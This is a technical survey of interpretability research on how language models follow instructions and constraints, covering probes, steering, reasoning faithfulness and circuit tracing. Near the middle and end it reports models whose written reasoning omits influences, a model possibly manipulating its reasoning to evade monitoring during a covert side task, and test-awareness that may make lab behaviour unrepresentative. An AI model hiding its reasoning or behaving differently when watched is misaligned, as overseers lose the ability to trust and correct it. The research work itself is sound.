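Specificity, the remaining part of causal validity, is especially important for constraints. Barez and colleagues define it as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose that ablating some neurons lowers compliance with "answer in French" by 60 points, grammatical correctness by 30 and factual accuracy by 10. The specificity is 60/(60 + 30 + 10), or 0.6. This value depends on the choice of controls, because each additional control that the intervention affects lowers it.

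The faithfulness and completeness formulas measure only the target behaviour, so they can't show whether a circuit is specific to it. For example, neurons that the model needs to form a sentence in any language would also look necessary for answering in French.

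## Experiments on how models follow constraints

None of the narrow tasks in the circuit studies requires a model to obey a stated rule. Researchers who study rules such as "use exactly three paragraphs" have mostly measured how often models comply, and only some have examined the activations involved.

### Many constraints at once

Prompts in production usually contain several constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, varied the number of constraints from 1 to 12. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Code can check all 36 types of constraint in the test, and software discards combinations that no text could satisfy. Each of 15 models answered 4,527 prompts, and a reply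 passed only if it met every constraint in its prompt.

The average pass rate for a single constraint falls slowly as others are added, and closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

At k = 8 this gives about 41 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of replies meet all eight constraints. The chance of full compliance falls below 50 per cent at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

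Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulation, because each extra constraint is another chance to fail, and failing one usually makes failing another only slightly more likely. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure (0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1 per cent), probably because they mix very different models and prompts. A model that met each constraint 80 per cent of the time would meet all eight about 17 per cent of the time, which raises the average well above a typical model's rate.

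Some constraints fail together because they depend on the same property of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves counting sentences. This complicates intervention tests, since changing an internal variable for sentence count would alter compliance with several constraints, including some the model may not represent at all.

The pass rates do not show why a reply complied. When a prompt required code blocks, 82 per cent of the passing replies contained empty blocks. When it required sentence lengths to form a palindrome, about a fifth of the passes came from copying sentences in reverse order. A rule against digits had a 99 per cent pass rate on its own, but many short essays contain no digits anyway. Every prompt in the test has at least one constraint, so there is no unconstrained run for comparison. Scoring each reply on constraints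 that its prompt did not mention could still give an estimate of how often models comply by accident.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its token limit from 4,096 to 16,384, which means many of its earlier failures came from reaching the limit.

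Retries also helped less than they would have if attempts were independent. In that case, a model that passes a prompt with probability p would pass at least one of five attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The actual improvement was about two-fifths of what this formula predicts, because models tended to repeat the same failure. This is somewhat encouraging for mechanistic work, since a failure that recurs on the same prompt is much easier to investigate than a random one.

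### Predicting compliance before the reply

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict whether it will comply with an instruction. They paired five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a given sentence, with the same 100 writing tasks. They then trained linear probes to separate successes from failures in four models with up to 13 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance.

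Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks. They scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on a type of instruction missing from the training data. Increasing the number of instruction types from five to 25 did not help much.

A probe could work on new tasks and fail on new types of instruction, as these probes did, by recognising only the type and detecting nothing about the individual reply. If a model succeeded on 90 per cent of prompts with one type and 30 per cent with another, such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.81. The study's highest score was for Phi-3, which succeeded every time on one of the five types, so differences between types may explain part of that result. Scoring the probes within each type would show how much of their performance depends on these differences.

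Heo and colleagues also shifted activations along the probe's direction. This raised the rate of compliance by two to six percentage points, while shifts in random directions lowered it. The direction therefore has some effect on behaviour, but it is unclear what it represents. They found that it depends more on how a prompt is phrased than on how difficult the task or instruction is. A direction that represents how clearly a prompt is worded, and not any particular constraint, would fit these results.

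Simpler predictors do worse. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) asked two Qwen models to rate how likely they were to comply with a prompt, and their ratings were too high. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the prompt is according to the model, predicted compliance barely better than chance.

Long reasoning may also make the relevant information harder to extract from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, rather than whether it would follow an instruction. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. If activations encode constraints in the same way, a verifier restricted to linear maps could miss them.

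The definition of success also matters. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) scores whether an answer is correct separately from whether it is the kind of answer the instruction requested. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has followed the instruction to name a city but got the fact wrong. A probe trained only on correct answers would conflate following the instruction with getting the fact right.

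### Steering towards a constraint

Probes can only show what information is readable from a model's activations, so other researchers have tried to produce compliance by changing the activations directly. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran models on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained an instruction, such as "use only lowercase letters". For each pair, they subtracted the last-token activations without the instruction from those with it, then averaged the differences over many pairs. They scaled the average to length 1 to get a direction u for that instruction.

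To steer the model on a new prompt with activations x, they added c·u, where

c = z̄ − x·u

and z̄ is the average of x·u over prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 12 and the new prompt has a value of 3, the experimenter adds 9. This keeps the value along the direction within the range that real instructions produce, which avoids one way in which patching a direction can mislead.

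Without any instruction, the four models met the format constraints about 10 per cent of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent, and the written instruction alone raised it to between 60 and 90 per cent. Steering therefore had perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the instruction's effect. When Stolfo and colleagues added steering to the written instruction, compliance rose noticeably in two of the four models.

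The direction for German makes German words such as "die" and "dies" more likely. The direction for Urdu makes the tokens "Pakistan" and "Islam" more likely, and the one for Hindi does the same for "India", so these two directions seem to represent a topic more than a requirement about language.

When Stolfo and colleagues steered a model with the direction computed from "do not use this word", the banned word became more likely. They got the intended effect by computing the direction for "use this word" and subtracting it. An instruction not to reveal an account number might similarly leave a strong trace of account numbers in the bank assistant's activations. A probe would detect the trace, but steering with it could make the model more likely to reveal the number, in which case the prohibition itself would have to be elsewhere in the computation.

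Steering towards brevity cut one film plot from 324 words to 23 and helped models stay within length limits of one to five sentences. But the same steering direction worked for all five limits, so it makes text shorter in general and doesn't represent any particular number of sentences.

Steering shows that a direction can produce compliance, but not whether the model relies on that direction when it reads an instruction. To test this, researchers would have to remove the direction when the prompt contains the instruction and see whether compliance falls, then replace its value with the one for a different instruction. *SAIF* (2025) steers with features from sparse autoencoders, which makes it easier to inspect what the intervention adds. *MulDimIF* (2025) applies reinforcement learning on 7,906 prompts full of constraints and attributes the improvement mainly to changes in the attention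 modules. These modules carry information from the instruction to the reply, so they may be a useful place to look for the mechanism.

A model can also represent something from an instruction without using it in the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) told Claude models to think about a given word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. In every model tested, the activations represented the word more strongly than usual. In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation faded to its ordinary level by the final layer, and the paper concludes that it had effectively no effect on the output. The fading doesn't quite prove this, because attention could carry information from the middle layers to later positions. But a probe on those middle layers would have found the word whether or not it affected the output.

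### Training explanations to carry the answer

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to create the missing link by training. Their models read a problem, write an explanation in ordinary language (the rationale), and then make a claim that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid. The training minimises a sum of three errors:

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

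L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token, and L_claim is the error in the claim. L_cons is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the program's verdict from the average of the activations over the rationale's tokens. Minimising this error forces the activations to contain the verdict in a form the classifier can use. The weights λ set how much each error counts.

They then ran four increasingly demanding tests, checking whether the classifier could decode the verdict, whether its prediction changed when they swapped in a different rationale, whether patching the rationale's activations changed the model's claim, and whether the written explanation was good.

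The clearest causal result comes from two-layer models trained on an artificial task with eight possible states. The researchers copied the rationale's activations after the first layer from a run with one state into a run with another. In models trained with the extra term, the claim switched to match the copied activations in 73 to 89 per cent of 64 pairs, depending on the version, compared with 31 per cent in the baseline trained without it. Copying activations after the second layer never changed the claim in any model, but the architecture guarantees this because no later attention layer can carry the copied information to the position where the claim appears.

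The comparison of decoding scores is less convincing. In an experiment on Go, the classifier identified which of ten bands a position's winning chances fell into 81 per cent of the time after full training and 25 per cent of the time in a baseline. But the baseline's classifier was untrained, so it might have scored badly whatever the activations contained. Training a new classifier on the baseline would make the comparison fair.

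Another experiment used GPT-2 to judge short proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A classifier that read only the rationale decoded the verdict perfectly, but the model's own claim about the proof was right just 64 per cent of the time, so the model often didn't use the verdict available in the rationale. Patching the rationale had a large effect on the classifier, as intended, but its effect on the model's own claim was no larger than in some of the control models. The strong causal evidence about what the model writes therefore comes only from the artificial task.

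The gap was widest when models had to explain computer code. The classifier was right 98.6 per cent of the time, averaged over twelve properties such as running time and type of algorithm. Yet one model wrote that a program that sorts a list "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-2, the explanations gave the correct running time in about 18 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options.

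Ananthula and Kumarappan had deliberately trained these models on explanations that did not match the code, so the models unsurprisingly wrote such explanations. Increasing λ_cons ten-thousandfold did not change the text. The experiment is good evidence that near-perfect decoding can coexist with an unfaithful explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models trained normally. The models are also very small. Most have two to four layers, and the largest in the main experiments is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

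### Can written reasoning serve as the verification?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The bank's assistant might write "I must not reveal the account number, so I will decline", which appears to state directly that the constraint governs the reply. This statement may even cause the refusal, because the model's earlier tokens are part of its input as it continues, but the model could also have refused without it.

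Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared written reasoning with internal evidence in three models of eight or nine billion parameters. For each reply, they recorded whether the text stated a particular strategy and whether a probe detected that strategy in the activations. The strategy differed across the three tasks. For two-step questions, such as naming the mother of a celebrity's spouse, it was to identify the spouse first. For multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, it was to rely on the hint. For multiplying two-digit numbers, it was to add partial products.

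| Task and model | Detected and stated | Detected only | Stated only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Two-step questions, Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| Two-step questions, Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 57.6% |
| Hints, Qwen3 8B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
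| Hints, Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 29.9% | 2.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiplication, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 26.2% | 7.9% | 53.7% |
| Multiplication, Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 10.2% |
| Multiplication, Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% |

The nine combinations scored between 0.448 and 0.759 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The results for hints are the most relevant to constraints, because a hint is also a sentence in the prompt that may influence the answer. When the probe indicated that a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 23 to 29 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an instruction had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

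For multiplication, the probe's training labels came from an intervention. To compute 34 × 27, a model writes the partial products 238 and 680 and adds them to get 918. The researchers changed one of the partial products, say from 238 to 243, and let the model continue. If it then wrote 923, it had used the changed number. If it still wrote 918, they inferred that it had recalled the answer directly, although it might instead have corrected the error without showing the correction. In nearly a quarter of all its replies, Qwen3 wrote out consistent working even though the probe indicated that the answer did not come from that working.

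The results on two-step questions are harder to interpret. In up to 54 per cent of cases, the reasoning named an intermediate person, right or wrong, whose name the probe did not detect. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reached the answer by a shortcut. But the probe looked only at the last token of the question's subject, in the question and in the first step of the reasoning. The model must have encoded the intermediate name somewhere to write it, and could then have used the written name when processing later tokens. The probes were also only 83 to 91 per cent accurate on held-out examples.

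Hong and colleagues then rewarded agreement with the probe during further training, which raised their measure by an average of 25.5 per cent with the best method for each setup. Unlike Ananthula and Kumarappan's extra error term, this reward acts directly on the written text. The models changed how they computed in the multiplication task and what they reported in the other two. After this training, agreement with the same probe is no longer independent evidence, but agreement with other interpretability tools also improved.

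Another option is to check the computation behind each step of the reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao and colleagues traced how features inside a model combined to produce a step, then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones by the structure of the trace. The classifier detected errors well, but the patterns that indicated an error differed between kinds of task, much as Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new kinds of instruction. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty reasoning by intervening on individual features. Their method tests whether a step is correct, but a correct step may still have no influence on the final answer.

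The most direct way to check that influence is to edit the written reasoning and let the model continue, as Hong and colleagues did with the partial products. For the bank's assistant, one could change "I must not reveal the account number" to "I may reveal the account number" and see whether the number appears. If it does, the reply depended on that sentence, but it is still unclear whether the instruction caused the model to write the sentence. If the number doesn't appear, the instruction may still be acting directly on the reply through attention, bypassing the written reasoning.

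Written reasoning may become less reliable as evidence as models become more capable. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model may be better than the earlier Opus 4.6 at manipulating its written reasoning to evade monitoring while pursuing a covert side task.

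## Tracing computations inside a production model

A model's written account of how it reached an answer can be very different from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model at the time, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, the researchers instead found two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

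This finding comes from circuit tracing, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Researchers use it to try to list the computational steps between one prompt and one token of the reply. Some of the results come close to showing a constraint operating inside a publicly deployed model.

### A more readable copy of the model

The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to read because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by training a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are features that ideally stand for one concept each. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features at that layer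 are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers contribute:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations because its features can write to many layers. Many models repeat a concept from layer to layer to keep it from fading. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder whose features write to only one layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that chain into the first layer.

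Training minimises the sum

L = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i )

where y(ℓ) is the true output of the MLP, w_i is everything that feature i writes, and λ and c are settings. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises active features, and since tanh levels off at 1, it roughly counts them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. For a small 18-layer model that the team used for testing, the figures are 10 million features, 88 active ones and an error of 11.5 per cent.

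Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a rather poor copy of the original when it runs on its own. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, the replacement would often have written something else, so it can't be used to explain why the original wrote what it did.

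### Correcting the copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant, which they call an error node. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the corrected copy has exactly the same output as the original. This is true by construction, so it is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

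What the corrections buy is linearity. The effect of a feature s on a later feature t is now

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J(ℓ) describes the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum covers every layer from that of s to the last one before t. The value that t receives, before JumpReLU applies its threshold, is the total of all the incoming effects:

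h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

In an attribution graph, each arrow represents an effect, and its source is a prompt token, a feature or an error node. The graph ends at the logits of the possible next tokens.

A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The procedure takes the absolute value of each effect and divides it by the total arriving at the same target, so that the shares coming into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If S is the matrix of shares, the matrix of influences is

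B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the logit for "Bonjour" receives 6 from a feature for "reply in French" and 2 from an error node, and the feature receives 3 from the word "French" in the prompt and 1 from another error node. The feature supplies 0.75 of the logit's input, and the word supplies 0.75 of the feature's, so the word's influence on the logit is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The other 0.44 comes from error nodes, which have no inputs, so nobody can trace it further. In a real graph for the 18-layer model's continuation of "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the prompt's share is 0.61.

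Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. At the default setting, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, and the graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. For a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an invented acronym, the trade-off looks like this:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of important inputs accounted for |
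|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then manually label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group features that play the same role on the prompt. In another acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because all that matters is that the word begins with a "d".

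### Checking the graph against the original

A graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They finalized the feature labels and groups before measuring such effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results.

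Part of each test can hardly fail, however. The researchers hold attention fixed during these interventions too, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is the same linear calculation in the original model as in the graph. If the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Only the effects on C and the word are real evidence. The researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes too little, so they use negative multiples of the features' usual values instead. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but using negative values also makes a positive result easier to get.

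Broader tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of actually ablating the first feature (a rank correlation of 0.72). In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original and to the corrected copy and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, with much larger errors in the size of the response than in its direction. The graphs therefore predict local effects better than effects many layers away.

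A transcoder can reproduce activations perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose an MLP promotes French words when the instruction demands French, but the instruction and the customer's language agree in all the text used to train the transcoder. A feature that detects the *customer's* language would then reproduce the MLP's output without error, and the graph would attribute a French reply to the customer's language. If a new prompt instructed the model to answer an English-speaking customer in French, the error node would add whatever the transcoder missed, so the output would still match the model's. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even zero training error would not rule out a mismatch in mechanism, but they hope that varied training text makes it less likely.

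### Swapping the language of an answer

One result on Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the swap experiment with train times and cheese. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had much in common, and 20 of the 27 features the researchers identified as multilingual were active on all three prompts. Separate features represented the language. When the researchers replaced the early features that detect one language with those for another, the model gave the right answer in the new language.

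The researchers could also change the other two parts of the problem independently. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", it gave a synonym. An internal variable for language that can change while the topic and task stay the same meets most of the definition of governing.

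None of the experiment's prompts contained an instruction about language, so the model took the language from the surrounding text, as the shop's assistant might when a French customer writes in. An instruction to answer in French might activate the same features or work through a different mechanism. Testing this would require prompts in which the instruction conflicts with the customer's language. The answers were also single words, and the swap from opposite to synonym started to work only at about four times the features' natural strength. Setting features to values that the model never reaches on its own can activate pathways that it normally doesn't use, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

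### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later promoted the last word. The researchers had expected the model to pick the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

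The interventions support this reading. Suppressing the "rabbit" features and activating features for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the earlier word "like" to a transition that suited "habit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

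A word chosen in advance can therefore control how the line ends. This leaves open whether the rhyme constraint governs the line, and many of the injected words broke the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", injecting "green" produced a line ending in "verdant green". A more direct test is to replace the features for the required sound and see whether the model picks a word that fits the new one. Lindsey and colleagues injected other rhyme schemes into the carrot poem and report that the features at the line break strongly influenced the probabilities of the last word, but the test on 25 poems covered only planned words.

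The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder has no feature. The graph looks much the same in both cases, so a verifier who fails to find the mechanism can conclude little about whether it exists.

Breaking lines also requires the model to look ahead. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The prompt never states the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line, and that attention heads combine this count with the line width to estimate how much room is left. The model then breaks the line if the next word won't fit. They supported this account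 with causal interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count. The constraint is precise enough for code to check, and an identifiable internal quantity underlies it, though again no instruction states it.

### Two conditions for planning

"Planning" is easy to claim on weak evidence. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. They propose two conditions. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that

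1. causes the model to write that word or concept later, beyond the next token, and
2. causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

They call these forward and backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That meets the condition for forward planning but probably not for backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

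Hanna and Ameisen tested the open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" when it was correct. Setting the features that represent "accountant" to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying the features for the planned word by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to influence the article partly through separate features that select it.

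Couplets gave a different result. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the largest model's normal success rate was about 60 per cent. To test the second condition, the researchers took lines written with and without the injection, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although the injection had changed the words in the middle of the line, those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

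That finding weakens one argument about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a line can change after an injection without changing to prepare for its ending. Some of Haiku's lines do seem to build toward their endings, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and Haiku may well plan where Qwen-3 does not. Hanna and Ameisen treat the earlier work as causal evidence of planning. Applying their line-completion test to Haiku would strengthen the comparison.

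The couplet experiment may be more useful for verifying constraints than its mostly negative result on planning suggests, because a constraint can govern the last word of a line without shaping the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen replaced one required sound with another and checked whether the output changed to match, which is close to the swap the definition requires. But they multiplied the old features by −3 and the new ones by 7, so here too the model was processing values outside its normal range.

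### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They say that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample. They reasonably use these examples to show that certain mechanisms exist, but a company verifying replies to its customers could not limit itself to prompts on which the method works.

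Attention is probably the most serious gap in tracing how a model follows instructions, because it carries them to the reply. The method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the crucial step, in which attention located the word that had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option.

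The bank's assistant might have one rule for identified customers and another for everyone else. If the model chooses between them by attending to the second rule and ignoring the first, the graph would show information arriving from the second rule but not how the model made the choice. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

The graphs also show only active features, but suppressing a feature can affect the output too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress "can't answer" features. The model may invent facts about someone because the "can't answer" features were suppressed, but the graph won't show this unless a researcher thinks to include them. Similarly, a model could reveal an account number because a refusal feature was inactive when it should have been active.

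Error nodes are most common on unusual text, including the prompts an attacker would write. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

Features can also be too narrow to represent a constraint. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. If even "say *during*" has no single feature, a verifier can't count on finding one for "do not reveal the account number". It would have to assemble a different group of features for each prompt, then show that all the groups represent the same rule.

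### Inside a newer model

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out in October 2024. The analysis comes from the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of a model. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. It trained a linear probe to detect this recognition, and the probe gave a positive result between 8 and 17 per cent of the time during the experiments. Anthropic then suppressed the representation that the probe detected to see what would change.

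An analysis like this combines a probe with an intervention, so it can show whether a representation affects a frontier model's behaviour, but it doesn't trace the steps between them. It also matters for every laboratory result described so far, because a model that recognises a test might follow a rule there for reasons that don't apply when it talks to customers. A swap experiment that accurately describes how the model works in the laboratory would then be a poor description of how it works in deployment.

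### Do neurons already have one meaning?

Much of this trouble comes from studying a copy of the model. Error nodes and mismatched mechanisms would disappear if researchers could read the model's own neurons, and Arora and colleagues have already traced circuits that way. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American interpretability company, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable after all.

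Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

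Cammarata thinks that neurons in language models usually acquire several meanings by branching out from one. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's essay at length, including its example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali, which turned out to be "pr" words too when decoded and translated.

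The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90 per cent of poles are estimated to have one main job and about 7 per cent to have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata also judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, have one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

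As thezvi notes, the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The definition of a single meaning matters much more than sampling error, since by the Hoeffding bound 500 neurons fix the GPT-2 XL figure to within about six percentage points. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the examples still look to him like mixtures. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

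Nanda's other objection is that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to be sure they have found everything. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata answers, in effect, that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining one part of it. If he is right, a hidden role for the combination of points and socks would become visible as researchers explained more neurons, because later neurons would have to respond to that combination.

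That is a reasonable hope, but the unexplained remainder could still contain a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. If 2 to 4 per cent of them could not be explained, that would be about 9,000 to 18,000 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. The remainder would also exclude incidental uses of neurons that mainly do something else.

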